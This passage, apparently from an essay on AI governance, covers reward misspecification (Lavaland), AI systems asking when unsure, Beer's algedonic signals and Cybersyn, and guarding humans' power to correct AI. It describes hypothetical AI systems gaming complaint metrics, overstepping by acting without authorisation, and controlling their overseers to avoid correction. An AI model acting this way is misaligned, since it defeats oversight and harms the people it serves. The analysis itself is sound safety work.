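So what the system can infer from an omission depends on what the designers tested. If they tested the benefit system only while rents were stable and no eligible household lost its payment, they could have written the same list whether or not they cared about exclusions, and the system should remain uncertain. But if some test runs did exclude people and the designers still left exclusions off the list, the system would treat the omission as evidence that they did not mind.

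Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wanted a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and wrote a reward for maps with only dirt and grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while those that allowed for the designer having overlooked something reliably avoided it in the simpler versions of the test. They did less well when the reward depended on software that classified the ground, because it could mistake lava for something familiar.

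Uncertainty alone does not change what a robot does. Suppose that, by a robot's estimate, crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. The average is 0, so if the robot maximises its average score, it will cross the lava just as it would if the value were known to be 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robots plan for the worst case instead. But such robots also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer would eventually be more useful than avoidance.

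As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the method relies on the list being right for the situations the designers had in mind. A target that already caused harm during testing would mislead the system about what people want. The system must also be able to represent something close to the true goal to assign it a probability. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such a system, however uncertain, works from a fixed model of human preferences, which may no longer apply once the system has changed people's surroundings. This is a serious problem for government, because policies on housing or schooling can change what people want.

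Researchers have since applied the idea on a larger scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an AI assistant that helps a Minecraft player while working out which of more than 10^400 possible goals the player has.

Language models do not normally calculate such probabilities, but developers can tell them to ask when they are unsure. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had that instruction, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs of the 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. In one example, a user asked the model to send "Alice's" email to a colleague, and two emails matched. In a separate test of three models, requiring them to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by between 52 and 71 per cent, but also lowered the rate at which they achieved the user's goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

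### An alarm that anyone can set off

People harmed by a system can often report harm that the system has not detected. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer wanted organisations to have something like a sense of pain, which the girl who leaned against a hot stove lacked. He called such signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, and in *Brain of the Firm* he made them part of a general theory of management that drew on Ashby's work. An algedonic signal goes straight to people with the power to act and alerts them that something is wrong, without having to identify the problem.

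According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, Beer received a letter from Chile in July 1971, when Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over the country's main industries and doubted that it could manage them. The project that followed, Cybersyn, used a mainframe computer and a network of telex machines to manage the economy in close to real time (Cabinet, 2012). Factories sent in daily figures, and software checked them for unusual values. If a factory's managers did not correct a problem within a set time, the alert went to the level above them.

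Those alerts covered only indicators that somebody had chosen in advance, but Beer's plan for the public, Project Cyberfolk, would have let people register unhappiness about anything. People at home would turn a dial to any point between extreme unhappiness and complete bliss, and the television network would carry the readings to the government, which could see the national total at any moment. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, who described the dial as measuring "raw pleasure-or-pain reactions" to government policy. One new variable could therefore register thousands of different complaints, without the extra search time that thousands of separate entries might cause.

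Chile never found out whether this would work. According to *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018), the dials never reached the public, and Beer complained to his colleagues that they were not going to get the new system of government they had wanted. A military coup ended the government and the project in September 1973.

A national total would have hidden large losses in small groups. Suppose 4,800 households in a country of 10 million lose their housing benefit, and each turns its dial from 50 to 0. The national average falls by 0.024 points, which nobody would notice. Even if a government did see a fall, the dial wouldn't show the cause, so the government would have to guess which policy to change. And if officials had to keep the reading high, they might find ways to do so without improving anyone's life.

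Older alarms, such as courts, newspapers and elections, avoid some of these problems because they respond to different amounts of harm. A court can act on one person's complaint, and a newspaper needs only a few cases that make a good story. An election responds only when many voters are dissatisfied, and it combines their complaints into one choice every few years. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the public detected the harm early, but its protests did not oblige the government to respond. The government conceded only after one recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court, which had the power to make it change course.

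The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report the first deaths, and governments that want to win elections send food. China had neither safeguard during its famine of 1958 to 1961, when officials exaggerated their harvests and the leadership believed it had far more grain than it did. But Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's press and elections, which helped to prevent famines after independence, did much less about chronic malnutrition, because a harm that changes little from day to day is less newsworthy. General alarms such as a free press therefore work better for sudden losses than for gradual ones.

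Complaint channels also depend on people who can recognise the harm and are free to complain. An AI system that handled complaints as well as benefits could improve its figures by asking for more evidence with each complaint, just as it did with each claim. The channel therefore has to be outside the control of the system it monitors.

### Who protects the power to revise the list

All these remedies assume that people can still change the list, stop the system or strengthen its limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ability the key to their interactive solution and say that the robot must not hinder it, but their model simply assumes people have it. The power to revise the list is also a variable, and if nothing protects it, it can drift or be sacrificed like any other. It drifts as the benefit office loses the officials who could do the work by hand. A system sacrifices it when being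 harder to correct helps the system meet its targets.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that good aims do not remove that incentive. A system that is certain of its goal, and sees no benefit in being corrected, will expect human intervention to get in the way. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to kill people, but it may have a reason to control the few who can overrule it. Suppose ten officials oversee a system that serves 10 million people equally. Even if controlling the officials destroyed all of their welfare, total welfare would fall by only one part in a million, so a slightly larger gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss. The officials might keep their formal veto but be unable to use it.

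Clark's argument does not apply to a system that is uncertain whether its goals are right, because such a system has a reason to accept correction. People disagree about whether real AI systems are as certain of their goals as the argument assumes. But institutions have lost the power to correct while still appearing to have it. In March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of its Communist members. The Reichstag kept meeting until 1942 but no longer decided anything.

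The best reason to make the power to revise the list an essential variable is that its loss is so hard to repair. People who discover that they left clean water off the list can add it, but if they have lost the ability to change the list, they can't correct that omission or any other. Some parts of this power are also fairly easy to define. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats an off-switch as working in a given state if the agent, after waiting for a human decision and being told to stop, ends up switched off. A design can then rank a working switch above the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task makes up for a broken one.

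A working switch is only a small part of the power. People also need to know when to use it, be free to do so and be able to manage afterwards. An indicator for all this could be manipulated like any other. Counting revisions, for example, would encourage trivial ones, and officials could rehearse manual operation for an annual test and neglect it for the rest of the year. A good score might then reassure people who had in practice lost control.

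Asking the system itself to keep this variable within limits is also risky. It would have to decide what counts as a threat to human control, and it might act against the people it was meant to obey. If a parliament voted to reduce its own oversight, the system might treat the vote as a disturbance and try to reverse it, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant interfered with the customer's meal. Someone would also still need the power to change how "the power to revise" is defined, which raises the same question again.

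On balance, the power of revision belongs on the list, because the worst outcome of leaving it off is permanent. But people outside the system should control the trigger, and the power should be tested by using it. For instance, an office could run without its AI system for an unannounced week each year and change one of its targets at short notice. If either proved impossible, an outside body would have the authority to suspend the system.

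Constitutions deal with the regress by arranging the guardians in a circle. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments to some principles, including democracy, and the Federal Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment breaks that rule. Parliament elects the judges, voters elect parliament, and the voters rely on a press whose freedom the judges protect. No guardian has the final say over all the others, and an attack on one is likely to alarm the rest, just as a failing pulse soon affects a rat's breathing. This works only while the guardians can judge independently. If the judges, members of parliament and journalists all relied on the same AI model for advice, a fault in that model could mislead them all at once.
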